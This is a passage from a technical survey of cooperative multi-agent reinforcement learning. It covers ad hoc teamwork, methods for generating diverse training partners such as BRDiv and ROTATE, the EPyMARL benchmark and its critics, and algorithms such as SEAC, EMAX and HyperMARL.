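- If one controlled agent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins whenever the stranger chooses 0, which has a probability of 2/3.

An agent that trains alone with two strangers has no reason to prefer any policy over another, so it might learn to always choose 1, and two copies of that agent would never win.

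Wang and colleagues proposed POAM, which gives each controlled agent an encoder and decoder like LIAM's. The controlled agents share networks and learn together in teams that include uncontrolled teammates. The part that estimates returns also learns from the uncontrolled teammates' experience, which is useful early on, when they are more competent than the learners. If only one agent is controlled during training, POAM is the same as LIAM, so the researchers could test copies of a LIAM agent directly.

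The experiments used a predator-prey task and four battles from the video game StarCraft II. The unfamiliar teammates came from teams trained with five joint-training methods. POAM reached higher final returns than all the alternatives in three of the five tasks. In the two largest battles, a version without the agent model ended up about as good as POAM but took longer to learn. Copies of the LIAM agent did well in some tasks and poorly in others.

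A further test used strangers trained with the same five methods, but in runs that the learners had not met. Both POAM and the version without an agent model did worse than with strangers they had met in training. POAM kept a significant advantage in three tasks and a smaller one in the other two. Results were similar when the researchers held out whole training methods instead of single runs. These tests go further than the LIAM experiments, but the new strangers had still been trained together on the same task, and none of them was a person or a hand-written program. The controlled agents were also all alike and could not communicate.

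*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to divide credit in such mixed teams. The work came from the University of Bristol, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the ELLIS Institute Finland. Its theory has a term for every possible group of agents, not just for individuals and pairs, so it can represent an item that takes three agents to load. In a team of two controlled agents and one stranger, joint training accounts for only the three of the seven groups that exclude the stranger.

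Wang and colleagues turn these terms into a value for each agent using the Shapley value, a rule for dividing what a group has earned. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable members must get equal shares, and an agent's share in a combination of games must be the same combination of its shares in each game. Computing a term for every group would bring back the exponential growth that GPL avoided, since ten agents can form 1,023 groups, so they build the three requirements into the learning rule instead. They report that this made POAM and a simpler method learn faster and cope better with unfamiliar teammates. In some tasks, however, they got better results by dropping the requirement that the shares add up to the total.

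## Experiments in generating partners to train with

An agent that uses LIAM or GPL learns only the responses that its training partners require, so those partners have to vary. Designers can write the partners by hand, but for many tasks nobody knows what range of behaviour to expect. Designers can also train partners from different random starts, but then luck determines whether the partners differ in a way that matters.

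Several groups tried to avoid relying on luck by rewarding partners for being different. Most used information-theoretic measures of how far the partners' paths or actions diverge. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues objected in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) that partners may behave differently and still call for the same response. They call a difference superficial if the best response to one partner earns practically the same return with the other. Fosong and co-authors Carlucho and Albrecht were at Edinburgh, and Rahman had moved from there to the University of Texas at Austin.

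### Best-Response Diversity

Their method, Best-Response Diversity (BRDiv), trains each partner together with its own best response. It also pairs every partner with the best responses to all the others and enters the expected returns in a cross-play matrix $C$. The entry $C_{ij}$ is the return when partner $i$ plays with the best response to partner $j$. Training then maximises

$$\text{BRDiv}=\sum_{i}C_{ii}+\sum_{i\neq j}(C_{ii}-C_{ij})+\sum_{i\neq j}(C_{ii}-C_{ji})$$

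The first sum keeps the partners competent, because each must do well with its own best response. The other two sums grow when a best response works badly with the other partners. With $K$ partners, each diagonal entry has a weight of $2K-1$, and each off-diagonal entry has a weight of $-2$.

An example is a foraging grid with level-3 items on the left, in the middle and on the right, and only enough time to reach one. Partners 1 and 2 both walk to the item on the left, partner 1 along the top edge and partner 2 along the bottom edge, and partner 3 goes to the one on the right.

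| | Best response to 1 | Best response to 2 | Best response to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 (left, by the top) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Partner 2 (left, by the bottom) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Partner 3 (right) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The diagonal adds up to 9 and the other entries to 6, so the score is 5 × 9 − 2 × 6, or 33. If partner 2 switches to the middle item, all the entries off the diagonal become 0 and the score rises to 45. A measure based on paths might rise only slightly, since the two routes to the left already look very different.

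Rahman and colleagues tested the method in three two-player tasks:

- In cooperative reaching, the agents have to meet in a corner of a 5 × 5 grid. Two corners pay 1 and the other two pay 0.75.
- In level-based foraging, they collect three items on a 6 × 6 grid, and each item takes both agents. Efficient partners differ in the order in which they collect the items, and there are six possible orders.
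- In simple cooking, two chefs chop a tomato, blend a carrot, put both on a plate and serve it.

For comparison, the researchers also generated partners with three other methods. TrajeDi makes partners' trajectories differ, Any-Play rewards partners that a classifier can tell apart, and the third method uses independent training runs. A learner then trained with each set of partners and was paired with unfamiliar ones. Some of these followed hand-written rules, and others came from the competing methods or from separate runs of the same method.

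In cooperative reaching and foraging, learners trained with BRDiv partners earned significantly higher returns than all other learners with both kinds of stranger. Returns with rule-following strangers also rose with the BRDiv score of the training partners, whichever method had produced them, with a correlation of 0.77 in cooperative reaching and 0.80 in foraging. A path-based method also did well in the runs where it happened to produce partners with a high BRDiv score, which supports the claim that the number of different responses matters.

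In simple cooking, BRDiv learners did worse than the other learners with unfamiliar rule-following partners, many of which could do only part of the task. Paired with their best responses, BRDiv partners finished the dish in 17 to 20 steps. Any-Play partners took 30 to 35, and those from three of the five TrajeDi settings 53 to 233, often because they put an item down and picked it up again or stopped working. Learners trained with such partners were better prepared to finish a dish alone.

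Rahman and colleagues acknowledged that BRDiv produces only near-optimal partners, because its first term rewards competence. They compared this to pick-up football, where two strikers may play the same role at very different levels. They also argued that very poor teammates are rare in practice, because ad hoc teamwork assumes partners that meet a minimum standard. That argument holds better for finished programs than for people, who are often slow at a job they have just started. Team size is another limit, because the number of teams to generate grows exponentially with the number of members.

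### Covering every best response

BRDiv can itself prefer duplicates. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, working in Texas, demonstrated this with a corner task in which some mismatched pairs of corners also pay:

| | Learner at A | Learner at B | Learner at C | Learner at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner at A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Partner at B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
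| Partner at C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Partner at D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

A set of four partners, one for each corner, has a BRDiv score of 156. A set with two partners for corner A and two for corner B scores 200, so the method drops corners C and D and the learner never trains for them. Changing the weight on cross-play doesn't help, because the set with duplicates scores higher at every positive weight.

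They argued that the aim should be a minimum coverage set. A coverage set contains a best response to every possible partner, and it is minimum if removing any member would stop it from being a coverage set. In the corner task, the minimum coverage set has four members. A learner that can imitate all four and work out which one its partner needs is prepared for any partner.

Finding the whole set is impractical in larger tasks, so their method, L-BRDiv, approximates it with a fixed number of pairs. It maximises the diagonal of the cross-play matrix while requiring every diagonal entry to exceed the other entries in its row and column by a small margin. The four different partners meet this requirement because 8 is more than 6, but the duplicates fail it because they tie at 10. Each comparison has its own weight, which rises while the margin is not met and falls to zero once it is. L-BRDiv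 therefore does not reward pushing cross-play returns lower than necessary.

L-BRDiv found all four best responses in this task, but BRDiv and LIPO, a similar method, did not. In a matrix game with three best responses, L-BRDiv found all three and the other two methods found two. In foraging, it found five of the six collecting orders in three runs and four in another, again more than the other methods. Learners trained with its partners earned significantly higher returns with unfamiliar hand-written partners in all three tasks. In a corner task where mismatched corners give no reward, every method found the full set and BRDiv's learners did slightly better.

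These counts make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers generated three, four or six partners, exactly the number of best responses in each task. Nobody would know that number in an unfamiliar task.

### Partners that refuse to work with strangers

All these objectives reward low returns between a partner and the wrong best response, which are easy to produce. Suppose partners 1 and 2 in the foraging example both still go left, but partner 1 stands still unless its teammate first steps up and back, and partner 2 stands still unless its teammate first steps down and back. Ignoring the extra steps, the score rises from 33 to 45, the same as if partner 2 had learned to go to the middle.

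*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) calls this problem handshakes. Agents trained to do badly in cross-play learn to recognise it and then sabotage the game. A learner can get almost nothing from such a partner, because it earns a reward only if it finds the secret signal by chance.

Rahman and colleagues chose to allow sabotage in L-BRDiv because real teammates might behave this way. But a generated population is limited in size, so including a partner that cooperates only after a particular signal leaves less room for partners with different plans.

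One early remedy worked in Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards. It makes each observation equally likely to come from self-play or cross-play, so an agent cannot tell which it is in. According to *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, this fails when agents see everything, because there is no hidden information to reinterpret. The paper's own method, CoMeDi, also uses a mixture of self-play and cross-play to produce situations, then trains partners to do well with their intended teammates from there. CoMeDi trains agents one at a time while earlier ones stay fixed. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) describes this as more stable than LIPO's simultaneous training.

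In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), Lauffer, Shah and colleagues at Berkeley and Google DeepMind proposed the stricter rule that every partner must be a best response to some other player. In their small example, a hostile partner can always choose an action that costs both players a point, and the learner can do nothing about it. The rule excludes that action because it is never the best response to anything. The partner can still choose actions that the learner handles badly, but the learner can learn to handle those better. They enforced the rule by training each partner only to maximise its own return, while a helper agent called a manipulator steered what the partner learned. They discarded the manipulator after training. In their experiments, this method removed the self-sabotage that earlier diversity methods had produced.

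### Training against regret

In *ROTATE*, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) made a different criticism of BRDiv and L-BRDiv. Both methods generate all the partners before the learner starts training, so they may produce partners the learner could already handle. Most of the team was in Texas, and Yoonchang Sung was at Nanyang Technological University. Albrecht was not an author.

ROTATE generates partners according to the learner's current weaknesses. It measures these by cooperative regret:

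$$\text{CR}=V(\pi,\text{BR}(\pi))-V(\pi,\pi^{\text{learner}})$$

Here $V$ is the expected return of a pair, $\pi$ is the partner and $\text{BR}(\pi)$ is its best response. The method keeps the learner fixed while it trains a new partner that causes high regret. It then adds this partner to a collection, trains the learner with partners drawn at random from the whole collection, and repeats the process.

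Choosing partners by regret alone can favour bad ones. Suppose one partner guarantees the team 5 points whatever the learner does, while another gives 1 point if the learner chooses correctly and 0 if not. The first causes no regret, so the method would pick the second, which is worse for every learner. Adding a reward for competence from the start of an episode solves this case but still permits sabotage later. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot cook in a narrow kitchen that stops for good if anyone comes too close, but works well and looks competent with a teammate that keeps clear.

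ROTATE therefore measures both regret and competence from the states that the partner reaches with the learner and with its best response. Wang and colleagues proved a lower bound on the competence of a partner that maximises this objective. If the two weights on competence add up to $\Lambda$, the partner's average return with its best response over those states is at least

$$\frac{\Lambda}{\Lambda+2}R^{\max}+\frac{2}{\Lambda+2}R^{\min}$$

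where $R^{\max}$ is the highest such return any partner could achieve and $R^{\min}$ is the lowest return any partner could produce with the learner. With $\Lambda=2$ the guarantee is halfway between the two, and with $\Lambda=8$ it is four fifths of the way up.

The researchers tested the effect in a five-round game in which either player can end play for a one-point penalty. Partners that maximised regret from the start of the game were almost certain to end play in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never did. Even with a large reward for competence at the start of the game, the average probability of sabotage was 0.21.

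The main tests used foraging and the five classic layouts of Overcooked, where a delivered dish earns 20 points. Each learner was tested with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners per task. The table gives the percentage of food collected in foraging and the average return in the other tasks. Minimax Return trains the learner with partners that try to lower its return.

| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | BRDiv | Minimax Return |
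|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 77.2 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 100.3 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 175.0 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 44.8 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 66.8 | 77.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 87.2 | 36.3 |

ROTATE scored 16% to 86% more than BRDiv, even though some of the unfamiliar partners came from BRDiv. Its lead over CoMeDi was under 5% in three tasks. With programs that imitate recorded human players as partners, Wang and colleagues found no method significantly better than ROTATE on any of the five layouts, but ROTATE had the highest average on only two. The comparison left out L-BRDiv and Lauffer and colleagues' method, so it doesn't show which remedy for sabotage is best.

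It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from preventing sabotage. A version of ROTATE that measured regret and competence only from the start of each episode came closer to the full method in four of the six tasks than a version without the competence reward. Removing the collection of old partners lowered returns in every task except Asymmetric Advantages. Wang and colleagues also tested a larger team in foraging, with two controlled agents and two generated ones, and ROTATE scored 0.89 against CoMeDi's 0.67. But ROTATE trains a new partner and best response from scratch in every round, which takes a lot of computation.

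### Do the benchmarks measure adaptation?

In a well-known case reported in *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019), separately trained Hanabi agents scored 20 to 22 points with their own partners and 0 to 5 with one another. Researchers usually interpret such low cross-play scores as a failure to coordinate. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), Gessler, Ellis and colleagues at Oxford argued that these failures in Overcooked mostly have a simpler cause, which is that the agents end up in situations they have never seen.

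They illustrated this with a guessing game. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights one of two numbered bulbs. The other player can tell which animal it was from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, whichever button was pressed. The players don't need to agree on anything beforehand, but players from separately trained pairs failed when matched with each other because each pair had practised with only a few buttons. A guesser trained with a partner that pressed buttons at random was right with everyone.

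Gessler and colleagues collected situations from Overcooked games between ten separately trained agents and used them as starting points for further training. Each agent still practised only with itself. The average gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination, from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring. Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages already had almost no gap.

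They concluded that Overcooked is unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. That conclusion is too strong for two of the layouts, where gaps of 44 and 71 points remain. The test also paired only agents trained by the same method, whereas ROTATE's unfamiliar partners included hand-written programs and BRDiv partners, which may call for a wider range of responses. Still, part of ROTATE's lead may come from practice in more varied situations rather than better judgement of partners.

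The choice of layout and version matters too. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) counts Asymmetric Advantages among the layouts where a high score requires collaboration, but Wang and colleagues point out that each agent there has everything it needs to cook alone. Tisnikar and colleagues used a version with chopping and high-level actions, and found that many joint plans earn similar returns, so players depend on conventions.

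Gessler and colleagues built a harder benchmark, OvercookedV2, in which agents see only nearby squares and often only one of them can see which recipe to cook. It allowed them to compare two approaches to unfamiliar partners. Other-Play, the method of Hu and colleagues, trains a learner to avoid arbitrary conventions. Generated partners instead expose it to many conventions so that it can recognise the one in use. Gessler and colleagues represented the second approach with Fictitious Co-Play, which trains a learner with a population of self-play agents and earlier versions of them. These are the average cross-play scores, which can be negative because mistakes cost points:

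| Layout | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Other-Play improved on ordinary self-play in every layout, but its agents scored between 121 and 175 with their own partners, so most of the gap remained. It also requires specifying in advance which parts of the game are interchangeable, and in Overcooked these differ between layouts. Fictitious Co-Play did better than Other-Play in the first four layouts and worse in the last two. Its population was small and it had no mechanism for making the partners diverse, so the result provides little evidence about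 BRDiv or ROTATE.

The Test-Time Protocol layouts come closest to testing adaptation. The agent that knows the recipe has no agreed way to communicate it, so two agents new to each other have to develop a signal during play, using feedback on their deliveries. No fixed policy can do this reliably, and all four methods did badly.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other Chinese institutions, used OvercookedV2 to test learners designed to adapt to their partners. The learners were transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and adjusted to a partner using the record of earlier play, without further training. They were trained with partners from BRDiv, L-BRDiv, CoMeDi and Fictitious Co-Play, and tested with partners that followed hand-written rules. Partners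 never changed their policies, so any improvement had to come from the learner.

The learners often scored below random baselines and did not improve as they saw more of a partner. Giving them longer records and information about the partner's actions did not solve the problem. This is evidence that a varied set of partners is not enough if the learning method cannot use it. It is weaker evidence about the partners themselves, because a learner that does worse than chance may have failed to learn the cooking task at all.

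Agents built on language models raise another difficulty, since their training data may include descriptions of the benchmark. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) includes graded questions about how OvercookedV2 differs from the original game and what its six tasks are called. An agent that can answer them may do well with a new partner because of its prior knowledge of the benchmark.

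## Benchmark comparisons of methods that train a whole team together

A designer who controls every agent doesn't have to guess how the partners will behave, but training a whole team is still difficult for three reasons:

- The other agents keep changing. A foraging agent may learn that waiting beside a level-3 item is useless because its partner never comes. Once the partner has learned to come, that lesson is out of date.
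- Credit is unclear. An agent that wandered about while its teammates loaded an item gets the same shared reward, and may learn to go on wandering.
- Joint actions multiply. Ten agents with four actions each have 1,048,576.

The simplest approach is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment. Many methods for centralised training with decentralised execution instead train each agent's policy using a central critic, a network that estimates the return from information about all the agents. After training, the agents act without the critic.

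Others use value decomposition, which builds the team's expected return from one term per agent. The simplest version, VDN, adds the terms up:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}=\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed so far and $a_i$ is its action. The sum is highest when each agent picks the action that maximises its own term, so there is no need to search through the joint actions. Training fits the sum to the shared reward, which also divides credit for that reward among the agents.

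A sum cannot represent every task. For example, if two agents get a reward of 3 for loading an item together and nothing otherwise, no choice of individual terms gives the right total for all four combinations of loading and not loading. QMIX replaces the sum with a network that can combine the terms in more complicated ways, as long as the total never falls when one agent's term rises.

### The Edinburgh benchmark

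*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compared nine algorithms under the same conditions. The four researchers, all at Edinburgh, knew of no earlier study that had done this for deep-learning methods.

- Three algorithms were independent learners. IQL learns the value of each action. IA2C and IPPO are actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) together with a network that estimates returns (the critic).
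- Four had a central critic. MAA2C and MAPPO are IA2C and IPPO with a critic that receives the whole state. The critics of MADDPG and COMA also take account of everyone's actions.
- VDN and QMIX used value decomposition.

The 25 tasks each involved two to ten agents that shared one reward. Six were versions of two small matrix games, four were navigation tasks, five were battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), seven were foraging tasks and three took place in a simulated warehouse.

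The researchers tuned each algorithm's settings on one task per environment, with three training runs for each combination of settings, and used the best combination for all tasks in that environment. The final results come from five runs with different random seeds. They tested each algorithm at 41 points during training (100 in the matrix games) and reported the average return at its best point. They also reported the average return over all points, which reflects both how fast an algorithm learns and how well it performs by the end. The final runs took 138,916 hours of processor time.

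These are the best returns that agents sharing one network achieved in four of the tasks. In Speaker-Listener, one agent has to guide another to a landmark. The foraging figure is the share of the available reward.

| Algorithm | Speaker-Listener | StarCraft, ten units of three kinds | Foraging, four agents on a 15 × 15 grid | Smallest warehouse, four robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | −18.36 | 13.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
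| IA2C | −12.60 | 10.70 | 0.93 | 26.34 |
| IPPO | −13.10 | 11.37 | 0.67 | 31.82 |
| MADDPG | −13.56 | 3.96 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| COMA | −30.40 | 6.95 | 0.12 | 1.16 |
| MAA2C | −10.71 | 10.37 | 0.95 | 32.50 |
| MAPPO | −10.68 | 17.78 | 0.70 | 49.42 |
| VDN | −15.95 | 18.49 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| QMIX | −11.56 | 18.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Simple methods did surprisingly well. An independent learner had the highest average return, alone or tied, in 7 of the 19 tasks outside the matrix games, came within 5% of the highest in 6 more, and was clearly behind in the other 6. This count favours independent learning because it takes the best of three independent methods in each task. IQL, for example, did badly on the large foraging grids.

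The benefit of central information depended on the task. MAPPO differs from IPPO mainly in that its critic uses information from all the agents. In the smallest warehouse, IPPO and MAPPO scored about the same with two robots (20.22 and 21.16), but MAPPO scored far higher with four. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that four robots often block each other in the narrow aisles, so each needs to learn from what the others can see.

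Five of the nine algorithms, including both value decomposition methods, learned almost nothing in any of the three warehouse tasks, where rewards are rare. A robot gets no reward until it has found a requested shelf, picked it up and carried it to a workstation. Differences in training length may also explain part of the poor results. Algorithms that reuse stored experience trained for 4 million steps, and those that learn only from fresh experience trained for 40 million. Four of the five that failed had the shorter training, but COMA had the longer.

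The researchers concluded that value decomposition was effective in most environments apart from the warehouse. Their foraging results support this only for small grids. In the three largest grids, the value decomposition methods VDN and QMIX earned 9% to 38% of the available reward, whereas MAA2C earned 87% to 100%.

### EPyMARL and the two environments

The researchers released their code as EPyMARL, an extension of PyMARL. It added five algorithms and an option to turn off network sharing between agents, which was built into PyMARL. *MARLlib* (2022), which describes a rival library, notes that EPyMARL was limited to cooperative settings.

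They also released two environments, the Multi-Robot Warehouse and a configurable version of level-based foraging. In the warehouse, robots turn, move forward, and load or unload shelves, and each sees only the 3 × 3 area around it. An unloaded robot can pass under the shelves, but a loaded one must keep to the aisles. After a delivery, it must return the shelf to an empty place before fetching another. By default, the number of shelves requested at a time equals the number of robots. A harder setting halves that number, so a robot is less likely to find a requested shelf by chance.

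### Later comparisons and criticism

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), working mainly in Greece, built on EPyMARL to run a wider comparison than the earlier benchmark in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They tested eleven algorithms on harder foraging and warehouse tasks, Overcooked, and games in which agents see images instead of short lists of numbers. They also reported training times, which most studies leave out.

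They found that many algorithms with leading results in StarCraft and simulated football could do worse than standard methods on fully cooperative tasks. In StarCraft and football, the team plays against programs with fixed policies, so it needs skills such as surviving an attack. Foraging on a large grid requires agents to search together and then act at the same moment. An algorithm's ranking on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how it would rank on the other.

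According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method may look strong because of a particular map, number of agents, reward design, programming detail or random start. Benchmarks can also become outdated. Methods could overfit the fixed maps in the original StarCraft challenge, so its successor, SMACv2, generates new scenarios. In the newer *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), popular algorithms again struggled with exploration, long-term planning and credit assignment, in teams of no more than four agents.

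Another criticism is that equal returns in the Edinburgh benchmark may conceal very different teamwork. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) of the University of Virginia measured how often agents got in each other's way and how many took part, as well as the return. When they penalised agents for going after the same task, the agents coordinated differently but the return hardly changed.

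According to *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a ranking of methods can depend on which reward the benchmark uses. It addresses this by running the same game with agents that receive their own payoff, a weighted mixture of payoffs, or the group average. Agents in the Edinburgh benchmark always shared one reward, so the results may not apply to agents with separate interests.

*Rollout Cards* (2026), summarised on the group's *Publications* page, addresses a related problem with agents built on language models. Charlie Masters, Ziyuan Liu and Albrecht audited 50 popular programs for training and testing agents, and found that none reported the number of failed or skipped runs alongside its main scores. Regrading saved outputs under a different reporting rule changed scores by as much as 20.9 percentage points and sometimes reversed the ranking of leading models.

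### Learning when rewards are rare

Several of the group's algorithms address weaknesses that appeared in the benchmark. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020) addresses rare rewards. If one robot in a team happens to make a delivery, a teammate that learns independently gains nothing from it. The paper's method, SEAC, keeps a separate policy for each agent but trains every agent on the experience of all of them.

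An agent cannot simply treat another's experience as its own, because the other agent chose its actions by a different policy. SEAC corrects for this with an importance weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=\ell_i(D_i)+\lambda\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{\pi_i(a^k\mid o^k)}{\pi_k(a^k\mid o^k)}\,\ell_i(D_k)$$

Here $\ell_i(D_k)$ is agent $i$'s ordinary actor-critic loss on agent $k$'s latest experience, and $o^k$ and $a^k$ are what agent $k$ observed and did. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1. If agent $k$ took an action with probability 0.5 and agent $i$ would have taken it with probability 0.25, that action counts half as much in agent $i$'s loss as one of agent $i$'s own.

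In a 10 × 20 warehouse with four robots, SEAC averaged 23.96 deliveries per episode, compared with 13.75 for independent learners and 9.53 for a team with one shared policy. In a predator-prey task that rewarded only captures, SEAC learned to catch the prey but the other two did not. SEAC needed up to 70% fewer training steps and at most 3.9% more computing time. The researchers had tuned the settings for the independent learners, so better tuning is unlikely to explain SEAC's lead.

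Christianos and colleagues suggest that SEAC works because the agents improve at similar rates. In teams whose robots learned independently, a robot that learned early made most of the deliveries, which left the others with little to learn from. SEAC requires that agents have the same kinds of observations and actions, and that one agent's experience be useful to another. QMIX scored higher than SEAC in a small cooperative foraging task, and no method learned to win a StarCraft battle that gave a reward only at the end.

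In *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues (2023) tried to make agents explore situations where they need to cooperate. Most value-based methods explore by occasionally choosing a random action, so two agents rarely try to pick up a heavy item at the same moment. The team came from Edinburgh and four other universities, and did part of the work at Huawei.

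Their method, EMAX, trains several value networks instead of one. During exploration, an agent picks the action with the highest

$$Q^{\text{mean}}(a)+\beta\,Q^{\text{std}}(a)$$

where $Q^{\text{mean}}$ is the average of the networks' estimates, $Q^{\text{std}}$ is their standard deviation, and $\beta$ sets how much disagreement counts. The result of a loading attempt depends on whether the partner also tries, so the networks tend to disagree about it. Suppose that five networks value loading at 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and all value moving away at 0.5. Loading has the lower average, 0.4, but a standard deviation of 0.49. If $\beta$ is 1, it scores 0.89 and the agent tries it. Averaging the networks also makes training steadier, and after training the agent takes the action that most of its networks prefer.

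With five networks, EMAX raised the average return over 21 tasks by 60% for independent Q-learning, 47% for VDN and 539% for QMIX. The QMIX figure is so high partly because QMIX without EMAX learned nothing in several tasks. In the four tasks with larger warehouses, independent Q-learning with EMAX did better than every other method, including MAPPO. Value-based methods can therefore learn from very rare rewards if they explore well, but QMIX failed in the warehouse even with EMAX. Using EMAX made training take 90% to 97% longer.

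In ablation tests, the exploration rule helped a great deal in foraging but only slightly in a navigation task with frequent rewards. In another test, agents using the rule stayed closer to food and tried to load more often when an item needed several agents.

### One network for many agents

In the Edinburgh benchmark, letting all agents share one network raised average returns in every environment except the matrix games. Sharing gives the network more data and saves computation, but it works less well if agents have different jobs. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that run a restaurant, where the cooks can all learn chopping together but almost nothing they learn would help the waiters.

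Their method sorts the agents into groups before training:

1. The agents act at random while the program records what they observe, do and earn.
2. An encoder turns each agent's number into a short vector.
3. A decoder receives this vector and the agent's current observation and action, and predicts its next observation and reward. To help the decoder, the vector has to capture how this agent differs from the others.
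4. A clustering program groups agents with similar vectors, and each group then trains one shared network.

In a simulated warehouse where 16 robots of two kinds had to deliver shelves of different colours, the method achieved a return of 32.27, compared with 0.33 for separate networks, 1.03 for a single shared network, and 21.30 for a shared network that also received each agent's number. The method could train 200 agents in a navigation task, where the researchers found that 200 separate networks required too much computation to run. Enlarging the single network did not solve the problem, which suggests that agents with different jobs interfere with each other's learning.

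*Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an outside study, reports that the method improved on plain sharing in only one of four StarCraft tasks and did no better or worse in the other three. Those three included the battle with three kinds of unit, where Christianos and colleagues had found a clear gain. The method also cannot separate agents that have the same abilities and rewards but should take on different roles, because such agents look alike before training.

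Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, looked for the cause of the interference. Tessera and Amos Storkey were at Edinburgh, Rahman was in Texas and Albrecht was at DeepFlow. They compared the usual options in two games, one that rewards agents for choosing different actions and one for choosing the same action. The table gives the average reward, out of a maximum of 1.

| Game | Separate networks | One shared network | Shared network with agent's number |
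|---|---|---|---|
| Different actions, 2 agents | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Different actions, 16 agents | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Same action, 2 agents | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Same action, 16 agents | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The training updates for different agents pulled the shared network in opposing directions, even though adding the agent's number should in principle let one network give each agent its own behaviour. When the researchers removed the observations and left only the number, the conflict almost disappeared and the agents did better in the game that rewards different actions, so the problem came from combining the two inputs in one network.

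Most tasks require observations, so HyperMARL keeps both inputs but separates them. A hypernetwork receives a vector for agent $i$ and produces the weights of that agent's policy network. Only the policy network receives the observations. All agents train the same hypernetwork, so they still learn from one another.

Tessera and colleagues tested HyperMARL in 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents and compared it with six other approaches. In a task where four agents have to spread out to different targets, it did as well as giving each agent its own network, while ordinary network sharing did poorly. In tests where each agent controls part of a simulated body, it had the highest average score in three of four tasks. It was also the only method with a shared policy network that learned steadily to control a humanoid divided among 17 agents. In StarCraft-style battles, where agents do best by behaving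 similarly, it did about as well as ordinary network sharing.

Feeding observations into the hypernetwork made the results worse, which supports the explanation. The main cost is a larger number of weights to train.

### The climbing game and Pareto Actor-Critic

Better exploration and better networks do not help if every agent has a good reason to avoid the best joint action. The climbing game, one of the benchmark's matrix games, shows how this happens. Both agents receive the payoff in the table:

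| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Both agents playing A is a Nash equilibrium and gives the highest payoff. Both playing B is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switches on its own gets at most 6.

Early in training, agents choose more or less at random. Against a random partner, agent 1 averages −6.33 from A, −7.67 from B and 3.67 from C, while agent 2 averages −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. Both therefore drift towards C. Once agent 1 mostly plays C, agent 2 does better with B, which gives it 6 instead of 5. Agent 1 then also does better with B, which gives it 7 instead of 6. This is the worse equilibrium, and either agent would lose 37 points by trying A alone. If agent 2 plays only A or B, agent 1 should choose A only if the probability of agent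 2 playing A is above 77%.

Most algorithms in the benchmark settled on playing B. Over the 25 rounds of an episode, this gave a return of 175, while the best possible return was 275. Six of the nine algorithms averaged exactly 175, and the best, IQL, averaged 195.

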